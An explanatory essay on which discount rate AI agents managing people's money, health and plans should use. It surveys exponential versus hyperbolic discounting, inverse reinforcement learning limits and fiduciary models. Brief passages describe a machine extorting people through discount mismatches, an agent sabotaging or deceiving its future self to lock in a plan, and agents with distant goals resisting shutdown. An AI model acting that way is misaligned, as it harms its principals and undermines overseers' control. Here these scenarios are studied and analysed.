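# Should long-lived AI agents adopt human time preferences when acting for people?

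## What time preference is and why an agent's lifespan raises the question

Time preference is how much less (or more) someone values an outcome because it comes later. Most people would rather have a good thing this year than the same good thing in ten years, partly because they are impatient and partly because they may be dead by then. An AI agent has no natural lifespan, and its designers need not make it impatient. So someone has to decide how much a delay should count when the agent chooses for its principal, the person it acts for.

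Consumer agents with some authority over money and accounts became widely available in late 2026. Meta launched one called Muse on September 8. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate and pay, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, later that month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on December 2. Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

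Most of this work is short-term. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. A user can let an agent request a refund without knowing how patient it is. But agents are also meant to pursue longer-term goals. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, says Muse can take on goals such as yearlong exercise plans and new businesses, and quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on future agents that will work around the clock on their owners' health, careers and finances.

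Some of this has already begun in investing. The brokerage Robinhood is offering trading agents to millions of its users (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied a more modest tool, a conversational assistant on a wealth-management platform, and found that investors used it for retirement planning, among other things. Those who adopted it moved 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual stocks towards index funds, so AI advice already changes what people hold for the long run.

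For now, both Muse and Dots ask for the user's approval before a purchase. OpenAI expects users to come to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time period (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). When a person approves each choice, that person's own impatience affects the decision. But if an agent has standing authority over a retirement account for thirty years, it will make most choices between sooner and later without anyone reviewing them. It then needs its own rule for making those choices, even if the rule is to treat all dates alike.

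### Discount rates and preference reversals

The standard way to put a number on time preference is exponential discounting. A benefit of size X that arrives after t years has a present value of

X · δ^t, or equivalently X · e^(−ρt).

Here δ is the discount factor, the fraction of value that survives one year of delay, and ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which value falls with delay. They are related by δ = e^(−ρ), so a higher rate means a lower factor and less patience. Machine-learning papers usually write γ for the factor. At a rate of 5% a year, the factor is about 0.951. Someone who discounts at 5% and someone who does not discount at all will differ by less than half a percent on the value of a benefit one month away, but by a factor of about 4.5 on one 30 years away.

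Paul Samuelson proposed this formula in 1937 without basing it on observations of how people behave, and he stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) quote that remark in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* when they warn AI theorists not to mistake the formula for a requirement of rationality. The formula is convenient because someone who follows it never changes their mind merely because time has passed. Suppose you must choose between X one period from now and Y two periods from now. Today you prefer X if δX > δ²Y. When the first date arrives, you prefer X if X > δY, which is the same condition.

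Psychologists often describe people with a different curve, hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and shallow later. It multiplies a benefit t periods away by 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1 per day, waiting one day instead of none halves a benefit's value, while waiting eleven days instead of ten reduces it by only about 8%. A simpler formula isolates present bias, the extra weight that people put on the immediate moment. It gives the present a weight of 1 and every later date a weight of β · δ^t, with β below 1, so all the extra impatience is between the present and any later date.

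People with curves like these can abandon their plans even when the offer stays the same. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of someone with the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + t), where t counts days, who can choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 16/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30/3 = 10, so the person plans to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is available at once and worth 16, while the 30 is a day away and worth 30/2 = 15, so the person takes the 16.

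Real people do this too. Many say they would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Present bias with β = 0.8 and negligible daily discounting is enough to produce the switch. A month ahead, a person with this bias values the $100 at $80 and the $110 at $88. On the day, they value the $100 at its full amount and the $110 still at $88.

Economists describe people as naive if they don't foresee this and sophisticated if they do. In Miller and Yampolskiy's illustration, the naive person puts off cleaning a room every day, sincerely believing they will do it tomorrow. The sophisticated person promises a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow. Both can be rational in the economist's thin sense, which requires only complete and orderly preferences at the time of choice. But if an agent working for such a person is told to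 "do what the principal prefers", it can't tell from that instruction whether to hold out for the 30, as the principal wants on Monday, or take the 16, as the principal wants on Tuesday.

### Strotz's theorem and what it allows

Discounting is time-consistent if a plan that looks best today will still look best when the time comes to carry it out. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only kind with this property when the weight on an outcome depends only on how far away it is. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version of this result for agents that act in discrete steps.

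Write d(n) for the weight on a benefit n periods away. One period from now every date will be one period nearer, so a date that has weight d(n) today will have weight d(n − 1) then. For the two rankings to agree on every possible pair of rewards, the relative weights of any two future dates must stay the same. That means the new weights must all equal the old ones times a single constant:

d(n − 1) = α · d(n), for every n from 1 upwards.

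So each extra period of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, 1/α, which is exponential discounting with δ = 1/α. The hyperbolic person, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, fails the test because the first period of delay divides the value by 2 and the second divides it by 1.5. That difference made the person reverse Monday's plan on Tuesday.

Lattimore and Hutter then drop Strotz's restriction and let the weights depend on the agent's age as well as on the delay. They prove that such an agent is time-consistent exactly when, at every age, the weights it gives to the remaining calendar dates keep their original proportions. The original weights can follow any pattern.

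Discounting doesn't have to be exponential to be consistent. An agent that gives full weight to everything before 2060 and none to anything after is consistent, because its cut-off date stays fixed. But an agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead is inconsistent, because its cut-off moves forward with each step. Lattimore and Hutter give such an agent a reward that it can collect only once and that grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step the agent sees that the next one offers a little more and plans to collect then, so it postpones forever and gets nothing. An exponential agent would stop at some definite point. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, it collects 3/4 at the third step.

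The theorem also covers discounting for mortality. A constant yearly chance of death produces exponential discounting, but human death rates climb with age, so an agent that discounts only for the chance that its principal will have died does not discount exponentially. Its plans are still consistent over time. If S(t) is the chance of surviving from the start to date t, then someone still alive at date k has a chance S(t)/S(k) of reaching t, so the weight on every later date is multiplied by the same constant, 1/S(k). The passage of time alone therefore will not change the plan, though news about the principal's health may.

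Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that even a hyperbolic agent could make itself consistent over time by rewriting its discount function as 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. This ties each weight to a calendar date, so the agent keeps the preferences it had on the day of the change. If an agent acting for a 40-year-old woman did this with her preferences, then when she was 60 it would still apply the impatience she had at 40. Consistency is easy to achieve, but it does not settle whose weights the agent should use.

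### Why a later benefit might count for less

A discount rate inferred from someone's choices usually combines several factors. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) models the value of waiting as a reward, which typically grows with time, multiplied by a discount function, which shrinks. Its rule for all such decisions is to wait as long as the reward is growing faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two rates are equal. If a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year, the best time to collect it is after 1/ρ years, which is year 20 at a discount rate (ρ) of 5% and year 50 at 2%. At a rate of zero, an agent following the rule would never stop waiting.

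Impatience, which economists call pure time preference, is the part of the discount rate that would remain if the later benefit were certain, the person were sure to be alive and their needs were unchanged. Death belongs instead with what Tannira and Bettencourt call hazards, the things that can prevent someone from collecting a reward. Hazards also include illness, outside events and the reward itself perishing. The hazard rate is the chance per period that one of them occurs.

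Uncertainty about the size of the reward, by contrast, lowers the reward's effective growth rate and does not change the discount function. In Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, someone with risk aversion η values an investment with average growth g and volatility σ as much as a safe one that grows at g − ησ²/2. With 6% growth, 20% volatility and a risk aversion of 2, the investment is as attractive as a safe one that grows at 2%. A person with a discount rate of 3% would be right to turn it down. An onlooker who ignored the risk would wrongly conclude that the person has a discount rate above 6% and is very impatient.

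Growing wealth is a reason to value future money less. If someone will be 50% richer in 20 years, and the benefit they get from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to their wealth, a dollar then will do them only two thirds as much good as a dollar now. Money in hand can also earn a return, so even a person with no impatience can reasonably want it early.

Any competent agent should account for uncertainty, growing wealth and returns, since they are facts about the world and about what the principal will need, and hardly anyone disputes this. The dispute is over the principal's impatience, which is an attitude, and the principal's mortality, which the agent does not share. Choices alone do not show which of these factors produced them. Tannira and Bettencourt stress that, to an observer, slower growth in a reward looks exactly like faster discounting, so an agent that estimates its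 principal's discount rate from past behaviour may well mistake caution or poverty for impatience and copy it.

### One choice over twenty years

An example with round numbers shows how far apart the answers can be. A person has a pure time preference of 3% a year and a 2% yearly chance of dying. This split is for convenience and overstates the role of mortality, which accounts for a much smaller share of the rates that experiments find. The person's agent can secure either 1,000 units of well-being for them now or a larger benefit that is certain to arrive in 20 years. If the person has died by then, the benefit goes to an heir, who will gain as much from it as the person would have.

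Counting in units of well-being excludes the other reasons for discounting the future, because nobody can put well-being in a bank to earn interest, and a unit of it is by definition worth the same to rich and poor people.

An agent that copies the person adds the two rates and discounts at 5%, which leaves e^(−1), or about 37%, of the value after twenty years. If the agent ignores impatience and counts only mortality, it discounts at 2% and keeps e^(−0.4), or about 67%, which is also the person's chance of being alive to enjoy the benefit. A neutral agent, with zero pure time preference, keeps all of the value because the benefit will certainly reach someone who needs it just as much.

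| How the agent discounts | Yearly rate | 1,400 in 20 years is worth | 2,000 in 20 years is worth | The agent waits for anything above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the person | 5% | 515 | 736 | 2,718 |
| Counts only mortality | 2% | 938 | 1,341 | 1,492 |
| Neutral | 0% | 1,400 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The copying agent takes the 1,000 now in both cases. The agent that counts only mortality waits for 2,000 but not for 1,400, and the neutral agent waits in both cases. All three have the facts right and would give the same forecast of what the person and the heir will receive.

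The example includes an heir because the neutral agent and the mortality-only agent make different choices only when something outlives the person they act for. If the later benefit vanished when the person died, the neutral agent would have to multiply its value by the 67% chance that anyone receives it, and it would agree with the mortality-only agent on every offer.

### When the person's impatience drops out

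None of this matters for a large class of decisions. Suppose the offers were in dollars and the person could borrow and lend freely at 2.5% a year. Then $2,000 in 20 years has a market value today of 2,000/1.025^20, or about $1,221. Even a very impatient person should choose it over $1,000 now, because they can borrow $1,221 against it and spend it all today. The $1,400 has a market value of only $854, and even a very patient person should turn it down, because $1,000 lent at 2.5% would grow to $1,639 by the same date.

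Economists credit the separation result to Irving Fisher, who worked on the theory of interest in the early twentieth century. If a person can borrow and lend freely at one rate, the best investment is the one with the highest market value at that rate, however impatient the person is. Impatience affects only how they spread their spending over time, by borrowing against the proceeds or saving them. Miller and Yampolskiy similarly argue that someone who can borrow and lend at interest rate i must be indifferent between X now and X(1 + i)^t after t years, and so discounts money exponentially at the market's rate, however hyperbolic their own time preferences are.

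An agent that picks investments for a principal in such a market would therefore need to know the interest rate but could ignore the principal's temperament. Much of what people want from a financial agent looks roughly like this, which makes the question of time preference somewhat less pressing.

But the result holds only roughly. It does not cover health or consumption, and how much to spend this year and how much to leave is the central question in any retirement plan. Nobody can borrow a pain-free year from later in life, so an agent has no market price for weighing a hard course of treatment now against better mobility later. Much the same is true of effort, such as years of study for a qualification.

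Some assets are hard to sell or borrow against, like a share in a family business or pension savings that can't legally be withdrawn before a certain age. Ordinary people also face more than one interest rate. If someone pays 20% on a credit card and earns 3% on savings, insulating the house for a return of 8% a year is worth paying for from savings but not with the card. Whether they have savings or card debt depends partly on how impatient they have been. In all these cases the agent has to use a discount rate for its principal, and the market does not supply one.

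### Four answers

The agent's lifespan is no guide here. A human adviser ages along with the client and roughly shares the client's sense of how long a decade is. An agent may keep running for as long as someone pays for the computers, and it could hand its task to a successor with the same instructions. Its designers also face a mathematical problem that a finite lifespan avoids. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that adds up rewards over an endless future may get an infinite total, and then it can't compare one plan with another.

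Designers use discounting partly because it removes the difficulty and partly because, according to Lattimore and Hutter, it lets them explicitly control how short-sighted the agent is. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience. There is no reason to expect a discount factor chosen that way, or the discount rate a language model shows in tests, to suit decisions about a person's pension.

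There are four main proposals for what to use instead. The agent could copy the principal's rate, including both impatience and mortality, on the grounds that its job is to carry out the principal's wishes, not improve them. It could correct for the impatience but keep the lifespan, so that the only fact about the principal it discounts for is the chance that they will not live to benefit. It could use a neutral rate, which discounts later outcomes only if they may not happen or if whoever receives them will need them less. Or its designers could make it myopic, giving no weight to outcomes beyond a short horizon, because they fear that an agent with distant goals would have reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, even if its patience served the principal well.

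## The case for copying the person's own time preferences

An agent exists to serve its principal's ends, and those ends include when to enjoy things. A woman of 45 may want to spend her savings on a year of travel now, even though she knows the money would buy a longer trip at 65 and expects to be healthy enough to take it. She has not miscalculated. On the deferential view, an agent should no more correct this preference than her choice of countries.

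Overriding people's time preferences can also leave them much worse off by their own standards. The person in the earlier example discounted well-being at 5% a year, while a neutral agent would give up 1,000 units now for anything above 1,000 in twenty years. Suppose the later offer is 1,001. The person values that offer today at about 368, so the agent has given up something they value nearly three times as much to gain one extra unit. Clients would probably leave a human adviser who did this without asking.

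### Consumer sovereignty

This view rests on what economists call consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers are the judges of their own good, so an economy does well when it supplies what people want, whatever experts think they ought to want. *The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2000) describes how economists usually apply this principle to time when they judge public policy. They imagine a representative consumer and pick the path of consumption that this person would choose, using the person's own discount rate. The paper quotes Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz, who in 1970 saw little reason to ignore the time preferences that people's choices reveal when economists broadly accept what those choices reveal about the goods people want today.

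Arrow and Kurz put the burden of proof on anyone who would override people's time preferences. If an agent buys coffee rather than tea because its principal prefers coffee, it needs a reason to give less respect to the principal's preference for receiving something in June rather than December. Caplin and Leahy think there is such a reason, because they count a person's later selves as people whose preferences also matter. They acknowledge, however, that most economists have ignored such views or dismissed them as paternalistic.

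Robert Hahn similarly justifies discounting in general by saying that consumers care whether they get a dollar's worth of a good today or next year, and that a discount rate reflects this. The legal scholar Kysar, who quotes him, finds this a problematic basis for decisions that affect more than one generation. An agent working for one living adult mostly avoids that problem, because the impatient person also bears the consequences. The principal can also change the agent's settings or dismiss it, while no citizen has that control over a government's discount rate. So the case for deference is stronger here than in the policy debates it comes from.

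Copying also has a practical advantage, because people know things that their agents can't see, such as a family history of early heart disease, a pension scheme they don't trust or a large inheritance on the way. These are good reasons to want money early, but to an observer they look like impatience. An agent that "corrects" this apparent impatience will sometimes discard what the person knows. Copying keeps that knowledge, at least when the agent's decisions resemble ones the person has already made. It is much less safe to infer a single discount rate from how someone uses a credit card and apply it to a decision about their hip operation.

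### Choosing as the person would

Law and medicine have a comparable rule for people who can't decide for themselves. Under the standard of substituted judgement, a guardian or relative must make the choice the person would have made, even if they think another choice wiser. Under the rival best-interests standard, they must choose what would be best for the person. In an 1816 English case, Lord Eldon allowed relatives of a man who had lost his sanity to receive money from his estate, reasoning that the man would probably have supported them himself.

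Medical decisions of this kind often involve a trade-off between the present and the future. In 1977 the highest court of Massachusetts explained why it had let doctors withhold chemotherapy from Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. Treatment would have caused immediate pain and fear, which he could not have understood, for a chance of some extra months. The court asked what Saikewicz himself would choose if he could understand his situation. Critics have replied that he had never been able to form a view on such things, so the court had no preference of his to copy.

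A surrogate who follows the standard has to adopt the patient's attitude to time along with the patient's other preferences. If the patient always refused to accept discomfort now for distant benefits, the surrogate should refuse it too. An AI agent has an easier task because it can usually ask the person how much they mind waiting, and the person can correct it if it guesses wrong.

### Serving a preference without sharing it

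An agent could copy a person's time preferences by having the same preferences itself or by merely serving the person's. Two participants in an online debate about machine values, around 2011, disagreed over whether the difference matters. One argued that a machine must discount human welfare at the same rate as humans do, because any mismatch would let it threaten them. If it discounted faster than people, it would care only about their present and could threaten them with a horrible future. If it discounted much more slowly, it could threaten to delay their gratification.

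A threat is credible when the threatener would lose little by carrying it out. Suppose a machine cares about a person's welfare but discounts it at only 0.5% a year, while the person discounts it at 5%. Delaying a benefit of 100 units by ten years is a loss of about 39 units to the person but about 5 to the machine, so the machine could credibly threaten the delay. A machine that discounts at 20% could credibly threaten harm in the far future, because it counts a harm of 100 units in thirty years as a loss of about a quarter of a unit, while the person counts it as 22. If the machine discounted at the person's rate, it would lose as much as the person by carrying out either threat.

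The other participant replied that a machine using a "moral mirror", which wants for people what they want for themselves, will discount their future welfare the way they prefer, even though it doesn't value discounting itself. Similarly, an executor can spend an estate on the dead man's beloved racehorses without being interested in racing.

The mirror meets the worry about threats. What removes the machine's leverage is that it weighs a person's losses as the person does, and a mirroring machine does exactly that. The threat argument also applies only to a machine that wants something from people besides their welfare, since a machine with no other aims would have nothing to extort. (The participant who raised it separately wanted machines to discount their own rewards steeply, so that people could keep control of them, which is a different proposal.)

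Let w(t) be the weight the person gives to a benefit t years away and u(t) the size of the benefit. A mirroring agent picks the plan with the highest sum of w(t) · u(t), with no extra factor for the agent's own impatience. If its designers leave one in by accident, the agent will discount twice. With 5% a year from the person and another 5% left over from training, a benefit twenty years away would keep about 14% of its value instead of the 37% the person wanted.

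Much of the dispute about patient machines depends on distinguishing an agent's own time preferences from those of the person it serves. Whether an agent hoards resources or resists being switched off depends on its own preferences, while how it divides a client's savings between this year and retirement depends on the preferences it serves. The same agent can serve both patient and impatient clients, though it could hardly be both patient and impatient itself. A language model that chooses sooner rewards when researchers ask about its own preferences might still plan well for a patient client.

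### Which preferences to copy

An agent that defers to a person with present bias has to choose among conflicting preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's history as a "succession of separate selves" whose preferences may be incompatible. The agent could copy what the person chooses, what they plan, or what they would judge best after thinking it over.

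Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example that separates choices from plans. Joining a gym costs a person 1 unit, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. The person has the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + t). At the front desk, joining and then exercising is worth

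−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so the person wants to do both. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home.

Three people with the same tastes and discounting can handle the conflict differently. A person Skalse and Abate call resolute sticks to their initial preferences, so they join and exercise. A naive person joins, intending to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never join.

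An agent that copies the naive person's choices will keep paying for a membership nobody uses. It's hard to say this serves the person's ends, because by their own figures the result is −1, which is worse than never having joined. An agent that follows the person's plan does better, because it books a session and moves the dinner that clashes with it. But plans are biased too. At the front desk, the 16 units of effort are still one step away and count for only 8, so the person is committing to effort that will count for twice as much when it is due.

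A person's considered judgement is the most defensible thing to copy, and it is what substituted judgement tries to recover. One person may decide, on reflection, that their impatience is a weakness and ask the agent to resist it. Another with the same habits may decide that they would rather live well in their forties than be comfortable at 80. A deferential agent would rightly treat these two people differently. But if the agent has to guess what someone would conclude, it can attribute its own idea of a reasonable attitude to time to them, and so correct their preferences while claiming to copy them.

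### What behaviour cannot reveal

An agent might hope to avoid these difficulties by watching its principal closely enough. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a person's goals from their behaviour. The observer starts with a model of how goals produce behaviour and runs it backwards. In the kind of model that Skalse and Abate use, people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and they slip less often when more is at stake. The chance that someone in situation s takes action a is proportional to

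exp(c · Q(s, a)),

where Q is the value they expect from the action and c measures how reliably they choose.

With endless data, an observer who knows c could learn exactly how much the person's options differ in value in every situation, but not how valuable they are overall. If every option at the gym door were worth 10 units more, the person would choose just as before. The observer could therefore move rewards between dates in a model of the person without changing the choices it predicts.

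A second gym-goer likes owning a membership and mildly enjoys exercise, but has a bad back that hurts afterwards. Suppose the observer models both gym-goers as naive, with the same hyperbolic discount function.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | +2 |
| The aftermath of exercise | +30 | −6 |
| Value of joining, seen from the front desk | 1 | 1 |
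| Value of exercising, seen once they have joined | −1 | −1 |
| Plan at the front desk | Join and exercise | Join and go home |
| Exercise and its aftermath, without discounting | +14 | −4 |

Going home is worth 0 to both people. Compared with the first person, the second gets 18 units more from the exercise itself and 36 less from the aftermath. These differences cancel for someone who halves whatever is one step away, so both people face the same gaps between their options at the front desk and after joining. They will therefore join, skip and occasionally slip equally often. The aftermath follows exercise automatically, so nobody ever sees either of them choose it. An agent that does not discount counts the full 36 units, so it should push the first person to exercise and tell the second to stay at home.

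Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Their result covers all tasks that are certain to end within a fixed number of steps, except trivial ones in which actions don't affect what happens next. If the person and the agent discount differently over the first step, then whatever the person's true goals are, some other goals would produce exactly the same behaviour but require a different policy from the agent. More data on the person's behaviour therefore can't settle which policy is right. Since no exponential curve matches a hyperbolic one at every delay, any exponential rate the agent adopts will leave the right policy undetermined in some tasks.

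The result is a bigger problem for an agent that tries to correct its principal's impatience than for one that copies it. An agent that will face the same situations as the person, with the same discounting and the same habits of choice, needs to know only the differences in value between options, which behaviour reveals. But copying becomes a problem if the agent aims at the person's plans, because people with different plans can behave the same way, as the two gym-goers do at the front desk.

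New situations also cause problems. If a treatment had the after-effects of exercise without the exercise, the first person would gain 30 units from it and the second would lose 6. An agent could not tell from watching them at the gym which of them to book it for. Such cases will come up often, because people employ agents largely to find options they would not have found themselves.

The theorems understate the difficulty in one respect, because they assume that the observer already knows the person's discount function and whether the person is naive or sophisticated. A real agent would have to estimate both. But the theorems also overstate the difficulty, because they consider only behaviour. An agent that knows few people join gyms just to own a membership can treat that explanation as unlikely. It can also ask its principal, "Do you wish you went more often?" An honest answer would distinguish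 between the two gym-goers, which observation alone cannot do.

### An agent that cannot trust its future self

If an agent perfectly learned its principal's discount function and adopted it, and that function were hyperbolic, the agent would inherit the person's preference reversals. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that such an agent could not accept the choices it expects to make later. An agent by definition tries to maximise its utility function, which includes the weights it puts on different dates. It could be content with its later weights only if it already held them, and then there would be no conflict. It therefore has to treat its future self as, in some sense, another agent with partly opposed goals.

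In the example of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, the agent values those outcomes on Monday at 8 and 10. It can foresee that on Tuesday it will take the 16, so on Monday it would give up as much as 2 units to prevent that.

An AI agent could keep its later self to its current plan by rewriting its discount function so that the weights stay attached to calendar dates. But its creators may have blocked changes to its goals as a safety measure, or the change may conflict with something else it values. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might then reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information that self receives. The later agent would know that its predecessor had been better placed to decide, and might follow the old plan for fear of making a worse one. They add that this would fail if the later agent faced too wide a range of situations for its predecessor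 to cover with instructions.

Miller and Yampolskiy make a theoretical argument about artificial general intelligence and report no experiment in which a system behaved this way. Still, a pension manager with a reason to falsify its own future data would serve its client badly, even if all its preferences came from that client. Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose an AI's utility function to choose one with time-consistent preferences, which rules out copying most people's time preferences exactly.

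A mirroring agent can escape the conflict if its goal is to do each day what the principal wants that day. It then has no stake in Monday's plan once Tuesday comes, and no reason to bind anyone. But an agent whose goal is to do what the principal wants now, including what they now want for later, has a reason on Monday to put the 16 out of reach of both its own future self and the principal.

A deferential agent would hold a person to an earlier plan only if they had asked it to, as someone who expects to put off tidying their room might ask a roommate to hold them to a promise. For example, a client could tell an agent to lock part of her savings until a certain date and to release them early only after a week's notice. But she may later want the money at once and say that she has changed her mind, and the agent would again have to choose between her earlier instruction and her new one.

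## The case for correcting impatience but keeping the person's lifespan

The agent would weigh the client's two instructions differently if it owed loyalty to her throughout her life, both at 45, when she gives the instructions, and at 65 or 85, when she will live on what is left. It would discount a benefit for the chance that she will die before it arrives, but not for the delay itself. It would owe nothing to people who outlive her, except to the extent that she cares about them.

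In the earlier example, this agent would give up 1,000 units of well-being now for anything above 1,492 in twenty years, while the person would want at least 2,718. The agent needs a good reason to prefer its own rate.

### Whether a date can matter in itself

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic reason for correcting impatience in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought it self-evident that a prudent person cares equally about all parts of their life. On his view, they may prefer a present good because it is more certain, but not merely because it comes sooner. Philosophers call this temporal neutrality. The principle applies within a single life, so neutrality between different people needs a separate argument.

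Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, examines a more recent argument for the same conclusion. A rational person's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. The date of a pleasure or pain is such a difference, so a rational person does not prefer one pleasure to another because of its date. Podgorski tests this with Garfield, who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels the same to him on both days. Most people will think something is wrong with Garfield. If the problem is that the day of the week gives him no reason for his preference, it is hard to see why the fact that a pleasure comes sooner would give anyone a reason to prefer it.

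Followers of David Hume reject the first step. They hold that there are no reasons for or against basic preferences, and that a preference is open to criticism only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other preferences. They would criticize someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, but not someone who steadily prefers this year to next year. Podgorski agrees that arbitrariness is not a form of inconsistency, and finds serious weaknesses in most of the major arguments on both sides.

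An agent can show a person who keeps paying for an unused gym membership that their actions conflict with their plans, but it can't show any such contradiction to a person with a constant impatience of 3% a year. The case for correcting present bias is therefore stronger than the case for correcting steady impatience, though advocates of patient agents often fail to distinguish the two.

Derek Parfit gave a different defence of caring less about one's future in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival includes psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which usually weaken over the decades. The woman of 45 may be less connected to herself at 85 than to herself at 46. If she cares less about her 85-year-old self for that reason, she is responding to a real difference between them rather than to how far away that age is.

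But this defence justifies discounting only to the extent that a person changes, so someone whose character is settled would have little reason to discount at all. At an impatience of 3% a year, a person gives their life twenty years from now about 55% of the weight they give the present, which might plausibly match how much the connections between their present and future selves weaken. A present bias of 0.8 cuts the weight they give tomorrow by a fifth, which is more than anyone changes overnight.

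Parfit also imagined a boy who starts to smoke, knowing and hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. If the boy's older self is in some ways like another person, then smoking is close to harming someone else, and others have more reason to stop him than if he were merely imprudent. So weak ties to a distant self may make impatience more rational while also giving a loyal agent more reason to resist it.

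### Counting a person's later selves

Caplin and Leahy argue for a more patient planner without claiming that impatience is a mistake. They start from how people feel about the past. Suppose someone divides her spending between two dates and gets well-being of u₁ at the first and u₂ at the second. At the first date she ranks her options by

u₁ + δu₂,

where δ is her discount factor. At the second date she ranks the same options by

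bu₁ + u₂,

where b is the weight she then gives to a benefit that is already past. The two rankings always agree only if b = 1/δ, so an impatient person would have to value the past more than the present. With a factor of 0.9 a year, a woman of 30 would have to care about 17 times as much about an apple she ate at the age of three as about one she could eat today.

Caplin and Leahy find it much more plausible that people discount the past too. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than face it tonight, and would rather have a good meal tonight than have had it ten years ago. People lose past pleasures by forgetting them, roughly as they lose future ones by dying.

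So even someone whose plans are perfectly time-consistent will come to regret them. Suppose the woman of 45 has an impatience of 3% a year, leaving death aside. She will give up 1,000 units now only for more than 1,822 units at 65. If at 65 she discounts the past at the same 3%, the 1,000 units she enjoyed at 45 will count for only 549, and she will wish she had given them up for anything above 549 units at 65. She has learned nothing new, but she is now judging the same exchange from age 65 instead of 45.

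A planner who cares about both of them has to strike a compromise. If it gives weight a to the first ranking and 1 − a to the second, then each unit of later well-being counts, relative to a unit now, for

[aδ + (1 − a)] / [a + (1 − a)b].

This is above δ whenever the later self has any weight and b is below 1/δ. With equal weights, the planner is neutral between the two dates, so it would exchange the 1,000 units at 45 for anything above 1,000 at 65. Caplin and Leahy calculate that if someone discounts the future at about 5% a year and cares nothing for the past, giving each future year's self just a twentieth of the present self's weight is enough to bring the planner's impatience down to zero.

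They describe following only the person's present preferences as a "dictatorship of the present", in which the present self decides everything because it is the only one that can act. They reject the charge of paternalism because their planner has no preferences of its own and uses only those the person holds at different times.

The agent's discount rate still depends on how the planner weights a person's views at different ages. If people care nothing for the past and the planner weights their views at every age equally, it values later years above earlier ones, and an agent built that way would have a 30-year-old live meagrely to be rich at 80. The chance of death also changes the result. Suppose the woman of 45 allows for her 33% chance of dying before 65, and the planner weights her view at 65 by the 67% chance that she will be alive to hold it. If the weights are otherwise equal, the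 planner waits for anything above about 1,318 units, while an agent that discounts only for mortality waits for anything above 1,492. Kahneman and two co-authors proposed ignoring these shifting rankings and counting only the well-being at each date, which is a return to Sidgwick's position. Caplin and Leahy object that this entirely disconnects the planner's decisions from people's own choices.

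Caplin and Leahy (2023) also concede, in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, that the extra saving makes the present self worse off so that later selves can gain. A government can compensate one generation out of another's gains because generations overlap, but nobody can send money back to their younger self. They make an exception for people with present bias, who may want their money locked away even now because they expect to spend it otherwise. In that case, the present and later selves can all benefit.

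Caplin and Leahy would rather planners change people's incentives than give them orders. If savings earn 3%, for example, a government could subsidise the return up to about 6.1%, so that someone who discounts at 5% saves like someone who discounts at 2%. Caplin and Leahy also warn that planners rarely know enough to run other people's lives and often have agendas of their own. A company that charges a percentage of the money its agent manages has such an agenda, because it earns more the longer its clients put off spending.

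### A duty to be more patient than the client

The law already requires some agents to look beyond their clients' instructions. Fiduciaries, such as trustees, doctors and investment advisers, must legally act with loyalty and care towards the principal. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) distinguish an obedience model of loyalty, in which the fiduciary follows directions, from a best-interests model, in which the fiduciary uses discretion on the principal's behalf. They favour the best-interests model for AI because a user's instructions to a complex system never fully describe what it should do, and the system's design can influence which instructions the user gives.

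Their checklist for designers includes whether the system discounts future rewards and by how much. They doubt that a discount factor fitted to someone's behaviour shows what that person values, since people discount hyperbolically and the fitted number may be an artefact of the method. They suggest that an AI might instead assume one level of patience when learning what a client finds rewarding, then base its advice on a higher one. They also report Julia Puaschunder's argument that a data fiduciary, which looks after people's interests in their personal data, may have a duty to correct its principals' inconsistencies and even to be more patient than they are.

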